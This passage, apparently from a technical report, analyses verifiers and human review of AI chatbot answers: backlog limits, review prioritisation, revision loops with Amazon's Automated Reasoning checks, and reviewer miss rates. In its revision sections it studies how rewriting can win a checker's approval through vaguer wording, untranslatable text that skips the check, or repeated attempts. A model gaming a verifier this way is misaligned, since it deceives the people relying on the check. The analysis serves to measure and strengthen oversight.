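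Making customers wait doesn't increase either kind of error at first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a system for rationing human review of AI output, explains why this can't go on for long. A cap on each day's reviews protects the reviewers from overload but does not limit the backlog. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If revision stopped working at the airline with 45 reviewers, 455 hours of work would arrive each day and the team would clear 270. After five days the backlog would be 925 hours, and a new deferral would wait almost three and a half days. A correct answer about tomorrow's flight would then arrive too late and be no more useful to the passenger than a refusal.

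The company can also refuse to answer. Besanson requires this whenever no reviewer can respond while the decision is still reversible. In his example, a purchase order above €50,000 waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system denies it if none responds. He argues that letting the order through would make the human check meaningless whenever staff were busy. Refusing creates no false approvals, but it makes every false rejection final. In Amazon's test, 64% of the answers the strictest setting held back were correct, so an airline that refused whenever it was busy would mostly be withholding correct answers.

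*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding delay, pausing low-priority work or bringing in more reviewers. Extra reviewers who are as good as the existing ones don't increase either type of error, but they cost money, and an airline can't hire and train them during a storm.

If the company does none of these things, the reviewers may make the choice themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue is long, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down will check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on those. The company would still record these answers as reviewed, but its false approvals would rise. Overworked reviewers may also miss more of the errors in the drafts they do read.

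### Which answers to review first

Some services release answers unless a reviewer gets to them in time. With a fixed review budget, it may seem obvious to start with the answers most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a reviewer should also consider whether the mistake can be fixed. They score each answer as follows:

review value = (risk of being wrong × ease of repair × impact) / cost of review

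For example, an airline's chatbot might get a baggage fee wrong in one answer and overstate who qualifies for a refund in another. A reviewer can correct the fee from a table, but may need to reread the whole policy to rewrite the refund answer. Park and colleagues give number errors a repair score of 1 and an impact of 1, and overstated scope a repair score of 0.09 and an impact of 2. If the fee has a 50% chance of being wrong and the refund answer has a 90% chance, their review values are 0.50 and 0.16, so the reviewer should check the fee first.

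One test compared ranking answers by risk with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with that budget. But ranking by review value led to about 102 corrected answers, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk. This reduced the share of wrong answers that reached users uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%.

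The reviewers in this test were simulated, and a fixed rule determined which errors they could repair. Blocking a bad answer earned no credit, although an airline agent could do that without knowing how to rewrite it. Ranking by review value also left every overstated-scope error unreviewed, and it did worse than ranking by risk when Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by impact. A company that cares most about serious mistakes would need to give impact more weight, or use a team that can handle the difficult repairs.

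The method is less useful when a company holds back every answer until it is approved, because wrong answers don't reach customers while they wait for review. Ranking can still decide which customers get an answer first, but it would then make sense to start with answers that are probably correct and quick to confirm, which is almost the opposite of starting with the riskiest.

### When people read what the verifier passes

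In the cases discussed so far, people read the answers that the verifier holds back. In mathematical research, experts often read the answers it accepts instead. An AI system generates many attempted proofs, most of them wrong, and experts have time to read only a few, so the verifier discards the attempts it rejects. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that this reverses which error is worse. A wrong proof that gets through wastes an expert's time, but nobody will look again at a correct proof that the verifier has discarded.

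They therefore limit the share of correct solutions that the verifier may reject, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. With v as the share of solutions that are correct, r as recall and f as the false-approval rate, the number of reviews needed to find one valid solution is

reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − v)f / (vr)

The average number of solutions experts must read to find a valid one is one divided by precision, so precision measures how efficiently they use their time. If 5% of solutions are correct and there is no verifier, experts must read 20. A verifier that keeps 95% of the correct solutions and rejects 70.4% of the wrong ones reduces that to about 7.

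Nie and colleagues' verifier, OSVerify, separates finding an error from confirming it. One model reads the whole solution and then smaller and smaller pieces of it, listing anything that might be wrong. Another model checks each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The first model can flag doubtful steps freely because the second filters out its false alarms.

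They compared OSVerify with asking a model to judge the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes. When each method could reject at most 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions that experts had to read by 46% on average across three sets of problems. Training the model that confirms errors raised the average reduction to 57%. With the trained model, the reduction was 83% on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition but 41% on research-level problems.

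These figures are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation. With one of the two models they tried, the untrained version could not reject any wrong Putnam solutions without also rejecting a correct one.

A verifier that suits one arrangement can be a poor choice for the other. Amazon's strictest setting would require only 1.06 reviews per valid solution at the base rate in its test, but it would reject 85% of the correct solutions. The untrained OSVerify approved 29.6% of wrong Putnam solutions, and a verifier with that rate would have a soundness of only 94% on a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. An airline whose agents read every approved draft before sending it, and never see the rejected ones, is in the same position as the mathematicians and should choose its verifier by the same criteria.

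## Whether revision recovers correct answers without admitting wrong ones

An airline can reduce deferrals without hiring more agents if it rewrites the answers its verifier holds back and checks them again. An and colleagues defend their verifier's low recall partly by arguing that revision recovers correct answers the verifier missed. But approving a rewritten answer is an improvement only if the answer is correct and still helps the person who asked.

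### One revision of the park answer

The rewriting model gets feedback that depends on the finding. For an Invalid answer, it gets the rules that the answer contradicts. For a Satisfiable answer, it gets one scenario in which the answer is true and another in which the answer is false. For an ambiguous answer, it gets two competing translations and a case where they differ. For an untranslatable answer, it gets the passages that the system could not translate.

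In the park example, the chatbot told a senior that $35.40 was not enough for a low-season visit. The finding was Satisfiable, because she can get in if she buys 15 credits but not if she buys none. An and colleagues stop there, but we can work out the next round from the park's rules. If the model rewrote the answer as "yes, if you buy credits", it would still be Satisfiable, since 5 credits would bring her total to $39.74 and 10 to $37.54, both more than she has. "Yes, if you buy 15 credits, which brings the total to $35.34" should be Valid.

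"No, if you don't buy credits" should also be Valid. This answer is true, but a visitor who had enough money to get in could go home after reading it. An and colleagues describe the two scenarios as hints about which extra premises would make the conclusion valid, and the easiest way to follow one is to keep the "no" and add a condition. AWS also suggests asking the user about the missing condition. That would work better here, because the visitor could say whether she is willing to buy credits.

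### Two tests with different results

An and colleagues tested revision on customer-facing policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had been Satisfiable.

Their other test used ConditionalQA, the dataset from their main comparison, and allowed up to ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answers for every method, using that method's feedback. FACTS Grounding, which appears twice in the table, is a published set of prompts for judging whether a document supports an answer.

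| Share of answers approved after | 0 rounds | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 15.5% | 19.2% | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Ensemble of three judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, span-level prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON prompt | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
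| Single judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

Amazon's system approved 55 answers at the start and 123 after ten rounds of revision. These counts imply a test set of about 522 items, the same size as the preprint's. The last five rounds added only about 12 approvals, so a company that follows AWS's advice to stop after two to five rounds loses few approvals. About 400 answers were still unapproved after the tenth round.

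Vetting probably explains part of the difference between the two tests, because nobody vetted the policy models for the main ConditionalQA comparison. The answers also differed, since a third of the ConditionalQA answers were wrong by design, while the business test used answers from a language model. An and colleagues did not run the business test with unvetted policies, so how much vetting contributed is unknown. An airline that uses the 46% figure to estimate its staffing should expect to vet its policy first.

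### Which answers revision can rescue

The chance of success depends heavily on why the system withheld approval. An and colleagues give these results for up to five rounds:

| Starting finding | Became Valid | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | – |

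The averages cover only the answers that became Valid. The percentages come without counts, so 83.3% could mean as few as five answers out of six.

Invalid and Satisfiable answers do best because the feedback identifies something in the answer that the model can change. A Satisfiable answer often needs just one more condition. An Invalid answer needs a different conclusion, and the new conclusion may need conditions of its own, which could explain the extra round.

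Rewriting helps less when the fault lies in the policy model. If two variables overlap in meaning, the three translators may keep choosing different ones, however clearly the answer is worded. If the policy model has no variable for a subject, the system cannot translate a sentence about it. An and colleagues found that revising the policy model works better in both cases. AWS has since added two workflows that, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), help customers improve their policies with less manual effort.

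An Impossible finding concerns the premises, which often come from the customer's question. The passenger whom Ryanair denied boarding would get this finding whether the chatbot answered yes or no, because the formal rules don't allow for her situation. Rewriting the answer can't change the finding unless the rewrite drops the facts she gave.

### Whether the added approvals are right

The 46% in the business test is the share of answers that Amazon's own verifier approved. That verifier also supplied the feedback for the rewrites, so the test shows that a language model can use the feedback to get answers approved. An and colleagues report no human labels for the approved answers, so the test does not show how many were correct.

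On ConditionalQA, the human labels for the original answers don't apply to rewritten ones, except on 14 questions marked as unanswerable from the documents. An and colleagues count any approved answer to these questions as a false approval. After revision, Amazon's system approved 1 of the 14, the three-judge ensemble approved 9, and the single judge and both versions of FACTS Grounding approved all 14.

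This is the best evidence that Amazon's verifier resists bad rewrites better than the alternatives. But it covers only 14 questions, and with 1 false approval among them, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-approval rate is about 30%. The count may also overstate the judges' false approvals. If a model rewrote an answer as "the document does not say", a judge could reasonably approve it, but the test would count that as a false approval.

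An and colleagues also had two of the other methods judge the final answers. Amazon's system had a soundness of 89.9% according to the ensemble and 93.9% according to the span-level version of FACTS Grounding. They note that its soundness was the highest overall in this comparison, but high soundness is easier to achieve when a system approves only 23.6% of answers. A soundness of 89.9% means that the system approved 10.1% of all answers when the ensemble rejected them. Those are about 53 of the system's 123 approvals, or 43%. FACTS Grounding rejected about 32 of the 123, or 26%.

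These disagreements do not show that the approvals were wrong, because both judges also reject many correct answers. Before revision, about two thirds of the answers were correct, but the ensemble approved only 23.8% of all answers, so it rejected at least 64% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, FACTS Grounding rejected at least 42%. Even if all 123 of Amazon's approvals were correct, judges this strict could have rejected as many as they did.

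Agreement between judges would not prove that the rewritten answers are correct either, because judges built on similar language models can share a mistake. Two Claude models, for example, both wrongly concluded that park credits would not help. This test used only one judge, the same model that had rewritten the answers, and it approved 99.8% of them. People also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the model that wrote the answer.

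Soundness stays at 99% on 522 answers only if no more than 5 of the 123 approvals are wrong. In the preprint's main test, the verifier made 13 false approvals in 1,566 decisions before any revision, or about four per 522 answers. At that rate, revision could have added only about one false approval among its 68 extra approvals without missing the target. Someone would have to check the 123 approved answers against the policies to find out whether revision stayed within that limit.

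### How repeated checks add false approvals

Each round gives a wrong answer another chance of approval. In Amazon's main test, the strictest setting approved 1.8% of wrong answers in a single check. If a wrong answer stayed wrong through every rewrite, and each check were independent, the chance that at least one of k checks would approve it is

1 − (1 − 0.018)ᵏ

This comes to about 5% for three checks and 17% for ten. Correct answers also get more chances to be approved. The next table applies the same formula to correct answers, 14.9% of which the system approved in one check, using the main test's base rate of 67%.

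| Checks | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 38% | 5% | 98.3% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 80% | 17% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

Under these assumptions, soundness would fall below the 99% target at the second check. Precision would fall more slowly, because approvals of correct answers would also increase. A company that puts soundness first would therefore have more reason to worry about repeated checks than one that limits errors among approved answers.

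Real checks are not independent. If they were, Amazon's system would have approved about 59% of the answers after ten checks, but in the ConditionalQA test it approved 23.6% after ten rounds. The same answers seem to fail repeatedly, perhaps because the translators mishandle the same variable each time. If the verifier is equally consistent about wrong answers, it will keep rejecting most of those it caught at first, and the true figure will be well below 17%.

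The feedback could move the figure in the other direction. The language model rewrites the answer to satisfy the verifier, rather than making a random new attempt. This helps when the rules are right, but a wrong rule can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose Ryanair's policy model included the broad rule against refunds for passengers who did not travel, but had no rule about denied boarding. The verifier would then mark the correct answer, that the passenger can have a refund, as Invalid. The feedback would cite the broad rule, the language model would change "yes" to "no", and the verifier would approve the wrong answer. The 1.8% would not include this wrong approval, because the original answer was correct.

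The prompt in An and colleagues' test makes this more likely because it presents the feedback as an explanation of why the original answer is incorrect, even though 64% of the decisions to withhold approval in the main test concerned correct answers. The prompt also includes the source text, so the model could notice that the policy supports the original answer, but the prompt doesn't instruct it to keep a correct answer. A company could add that instruction and send the answer to an agent whenever the model and the verifier disagree.

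### When an approved answer no longer helps

A model can make an answer easier to approve by saying less. An and colleagues prompt the model to avoid being "overly specific", which reduces the risk of invented details but may also encourage vague answers. A passenger who asks whether she can have a refund gains little from being told that eligible passengers can get one. The system flags statements that are true regardless of the policy, but it could still label a vague summary of a real rule Valid.

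Some rewrites could also bypass the check. If the system cannot translate any part of an answer, AWS treats the answer as off-topic and suggests either sending it without this check or using another safeguard. An and colleagues instead count this result as a withheld approval. An application that sends such answers without this check could therefore release a rewrite because it was too vague to translate. To prevent this, the company could allow only original answers to skip the check.

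Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that removes doubtful claims under a statistical guarantee. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. The method deletes the claims below a threshold and merges the rest. To set the threshold, people label the claims in a sample of answers as true or false. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. With n labelled answers and an allowed error rate of α, it sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

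⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 labelled answers and an error rate of 20%, this is the 21st. If a new answer comes from the same mix as the labelled ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions among theirs. The chance that the 21st threshold is high enough is therefore at least 21/26, or about 81%.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then a leading model, and hand-labelled its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. About 25% of its short biographies were free of false claims. The method raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed 25% of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the claims.

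Deleting claims is safer than free rewriting in one respect, because it adds nothing new if the merging step is faithful. Kotte's formula gives the minimum share of answers a system must withhold when it can only release or withhold each answer unchanged, and deleting claims offers a way around that minimum. But deletion can't correct a wrong fee or add the missing condition about park credits. An answer with no claims left also counts as factual, and Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be high enough to leave answers uninformative or empty.

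### What later work changed

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found two practical problems. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so answers about obscure people were wrong more often than answers about famous ones. The method also deleted too much. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer.

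Cherian and colleagues learned a better way to combine confidence scores, which raised the share of medical claims kept under a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%. They also let the guarantee vary by question so that the method could keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers. The stated probability that an answer contained no false claims then ranged from 50% to 85%. For the vaccine question it was 63%, and the method kept nearly the whole answer. They found that these probabilities were accurate on average, but a language model had labelled the claims by checking them against reference answers, most of which language models had also written. An airline that wants at most 1% of its approved answers to be wrong could not use a 63% guarantee, but it could treat the low figure as a reason to send the question to an agent.

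Other work has changed what the guarantee covers. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. This matters when one claim depends on another, as the last step of a calculation depends on the steps before it. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) applies the guarantee separately to each group of questions, and warns that a filter can meet the guarantee while keeping too few claims to be useful.

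Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the approach on models given a reference text with each question. At high levels of factuality, the filter often left answers with little or no content. The guarantee could also fail when the labelled claims came from a different model, and it failed when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee but made the threshold so strict that far more answers came out empty.

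Chen and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether the filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also calculated it only for answers that were sufficient before filtering, which separates the filter's damage from the original answer's weaknesses. A company could measure revised answers in the same way. In the park example, "no, if you don't buy credits" would count as an approval in either of Amazon's revision tests but fail this one, because it omits that the visitor can get in with 15 credits.

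## Whether human reviewers catch the errors sent to them

An and colleagues write that low recall means more deferrals rather than more failures. This is true only if the people who receive the deferred answers stop the wrong ones. If an agent reads a wrong answer about refunds and sends it anyway, the passenger is misled just as if the verifier had approved it, and the airline has also paid for the review.

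### Soundness of the whole process

Let m be the reviewers' miss rate, the share of deferred wrong answers that they release uncorrected. Then:

wrong answers released = false approvals + m × deferred wrong answers

In Amazon's main test, the verifier approved 10 wrong answers at its strictest setting and held back the other 548. If human reviewers checked all 548 and missed 10%, about 55 more would get through, for a total of 65. Soundness would fall from 99.4% for the verifier alone to 96.2% for the whole process. An and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so these figures and the ones in the table are calculated here from their published counts.

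| Miss rate | Automated Reasoning checks, strictest setting | SelfCheckGPT | Defer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 93.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| 70% | 76.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

To keep the whole process at 99%, reviewers could release at most 6 of the 548 wrong answers, a miss rate of about 1.1%. The verifier's advantage over SelfCheckGPT also depends on the reviewers, falling from 6.4 percentage points if they catch every error to 1.9 points if they miss 70%. The airline would have paid for 915 more reviews to gain those 1.9 points.

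*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the same dependence in a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments. An AI system flags possible errors and people correct them, and each step normally succeeds 80% of the time. Using the AI's flags alone, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target when the AI's detection rate was lowered to 60%, and the number was the same when the reviewers' success rate was lowered to 60% instead. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag, raised the number to 25 with the lower detection rate and 24 with the lower reviewer success rate. The success rates are assumptions, not measurements of real caseworkers.

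### How misses change the break-even ratio

The break-even ratio of 17.9 between Amazon's strictest setting and deferring everything assumes that reviewers never miss an error. If the airline had deferred the 10 wrongly approved answers, its reviewers would have caught only a share 1 − m of them. The 179 deferrals that the verifier avoids therefore have to be weighed against 10(1 − m) extra wrong answers:

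break-even ratio = 179 / (10(1 − m)) = 17.9 / (1 − m)

The ratio is 19.9 if reviewers miss 10% of the errors sent to them, 35.8 if they miss 50% and 59.7 if they miss 70%. Reviewers who miss more errors make deferral less useful, which makes the verifier look better.

All the other break-even ratios from Amazon's test rise by the same factor. An airline that loses $500 on a wrong answer and pays $5 for a deferral should defer every question to its agents if they catch every wrong answer. If they miss more than 24% of wrong answers, LINC becomes cheaper than that, though the airline might still do better to spend the money on improving its reviews.

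These formulas assume that the miss rate is the same with and without a verifier. Reviewers could miss a smaller share of errors if they had fewer answers to read and a finding to help with each one. If agents who checked everything missed 10% of wrong answers, adding Amazon's verifier would reduce the number of wrong answers released only if it brought the agents' miss rate below 8.4%.

### Physicians checking drafted messages

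Biro and colleagues measured something close to m in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. The figures here come from reports of the study. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part in a simulation. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes as factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

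Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address each error, a miss rate of 65% to 75%. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Epocrates also reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, or 7 to 9 physicians per error. At least four others must therefore have edited each draft but left the error in. A company that counted every edited answer as a caught error would underestimate its miss rate.

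At a 65% miss rate, the whole process in Amazon's test would have a soundness of about 78%. An airline shouldn't adopt that miss rate, because it rests on only four errors. The physicians also had no warning about any particular draft, whereas an agent who receives a deferred answer knows that the verifier did not approve it. But errors made up 22% of the drafts in the simulation, and they may be less common in practice. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes an earlier study in which 7% of GPT-4's drafts were unsafe to send unedited.

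### Google's test of a system that defers all medical advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, a medical chatbot that leaves every diagnosis and treatment recommendation to a physician. The chatbot asks about the patient's symptoms and history, and a second component removes any individual medical advice from its replies. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

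The study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician with only a few years of experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and other physicians rated the outcome.

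Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. The independent raters approved of the reviewer's final decision in only 50.0% of g-AMIE's cases, though the approval rates for the two human groups were lower, at 40.0% and 28.3%. In most cases, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

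Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details in the notes. They based this finding on reading examples and give no catch rate. Such errors are relatively easy to check because the transcript is on the same screen. The reviewers' edits to the diagnosis were less successful, failing to improve its quality in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases and making it worse in 21.7%.

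The formula for m doesn't count correct answers that reviewers turn into wrong ones. Amazon's strictest setting held back 962 correct answers. If reviewers missed 10% of the wrong answers and also made 5% of the correct ones wrong, they would release about 48 more wrong answers, and soundness for the whole process would fall from 96.2% to 93.3%.

The study does not show how often reviewers in real clinics miss errors. The researchers did not plant known errors, and the raters may have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain. Actors followed scripts, and reviewers could not ask them questions, though some said they would have wanted to. The human clinicians had not been trained to conduct text interviews without giving advice, so Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. The time saving also comes from a comparison with a different study.

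### What happens when a machine has already given its verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no warning. An agent follows wrong advice when they reject a correct answer because the verifier held it back. A manager who never samples approved answers risks failing to act on errors the verifier didn't flag.

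The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a suggested category. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the AI system and chose its error rate, so the drop may differ with a real product.

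*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 programmers each completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed the defect in 43 of 71 attempts (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on its reviewers' confidence when deciding which answers need a second look.

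Deferred answers instead reach reviewers without the verifier's approval, which could make reviewers more careful but could also make them reject too much. An agent who rejected every deferred answer would have a miss rate of zero but would withhold all 962 correct answers. A reviewer's miss rate should therefore be reported with the share of correct answers that the reviewer rejects or spoils, just as soundness should be reported with recall.

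Results from real care are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the physicians might have paid little attention to the chatbot, and the comparison does not measure how many of its errors they would have caught.

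### High volume and rare errors

Reviewers with less time per case tend to let more through. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

In the programming study, participants who caught a hidden defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the difference was probably time spent fixing the defect, so it does not prove that slower reviewing catches more defects.

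*Flow-by-Flow* also cites evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This matters more as chatbots improve, because fewer of the deferred answers will be wrong. In Amazon's test, 36% of the deferred answers were wrong. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the verifier kept the same recall and false-approval rate, about 6% of deferred answers would be wrong, and an agent would read about 17 of them for each wrong one.

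A better chatbot also gives reviewers fewer errors to miss. At that base rate, the whole process could stay at 99% soundness with a miss rate of up to about 18%, compared with 1.1% in Amazon's test. Improving the chatbot would therefore be worthwhile even if reviewers became somewhat less attentive, but the number of errors reaching customers would fall by less than expected.

Reviewers' attention may also fade quickly after a failed check. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants some tasks in which the checks failed and a comment exposed the defect. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

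### Measuring the miss rate

A company can estimate m by putting answers it knows to be wrong into the review queue, unmarked, and counting how many the reviewers release. The software must block any of these planted errors that reviewers release before they reach a customer. If reviewers miss 10 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%. As with approved answers, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than 1% would take 299 planted errors with no misses.

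The share of errors caught can depend heavily on which errors are used. In the programming study, participants caught between 8% of hidden defects on one task and 75% on another. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows one way to vary the errors when testing an AI reviewer. Each draft reports financial figures for three companies and contains either no error or one wrong figure. The wrong figure might come from an old reporting period or another company, or have two digits swapped. The experiment also counts how many source figures the reviewer looks up, which distinguishes a reviewer that checked and misjudged from one that never checked.

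An airline could take its planted errors from past complaints and from wrong answers that its verifier has deferred. Errors made up for the purpose may be too easy to spot, and a queue with many of them will keep reviewers unusually alert. But feedback on the tests may help reviewers improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, participants caught 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although practice could also explain some of that rise.

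In a second review, two people check the same real deferred answers without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose the first finds 60 wrong answers, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 40 of the 50 that the second found, so the first reviewer's miss rate is about 20%. The second caught 40 of the 60 that the first found, so the second's miss rate is about 33%. The queue probably contained about 60 × 50 / 40 = 75 wrong answers. The reviewers found 70 between them, so they probably both missed about five.

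This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both overlook the same difficult refund rule, the true miss rate is higher than the estimate. They may also disagree about what counts as an error. While developing g-AMIE, Vedadi and colleagues asked three raters whether each of 1,309 chatbot replies contained individual medical advice, and the raters agreed on 80% of them. Planted errors avoid most of this problem because the company knows the right answer in advance, so they complement the two-reviewer estimate.

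### Whether the verifier's reasons help reviewers

An agent should be able to locate an error more easily when shown the rules behind a finding. In the denied-boarding example, the two conflicting rules would give the agent a reason to look for an exception in the policy. The programming study offers some support, since participants readily identified defects when a comment pointed to them.

More general explanations have been less effective. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining an AI system's decisions does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors that had serious effects when they used a long display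 of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The difference may depend on whether the reason given is correct. A wrong rule could lead an agent to change a correct answer, just as it can mislead a model that rewrites answers. The agent could spot a wrong rule using Amazon's fidelity report, which links rules to sentences in the policy. An airline could also ask agents to judge the answer before seeing the finding, which would take longer but keep their first judgement independent.

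An airline can test this on its own staff by showing the verifier's reasons with half of the planted errors and hiding them for the rest. It would need about 200 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. The test should also include correct answers that the verifier held back for a bad reason, because reasons that help staff catch wrong answers may also lead them to reject correct ones.

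## Which error regulated services treat as worse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided whether the airline was liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy.

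Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot is part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

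Moffatt's total award was worth about US$600, as much as an airline would pay for 120 deferrals at $5 each. But most misled passengers never file a claim. If one in 100 did and won the same amount, the awards would average $6 per wrong answer, slightly more than the cost of one deferral. Based on the counts from Amazon's test, an airline that considered only these awards would lose the least money by approving every answer. However, all 100 passengers may have lost as much money as Moffatt did, and an airline that also counted their losses would minimize the total by sending every question to an agent.

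The award leaves out the airline's staff time and the bad publicity, so it understates the harm to Air Canada. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Since the legal test was reasonable care, an airline that checked its chatbot's answers and still made an occasional mistake might have a better defence.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

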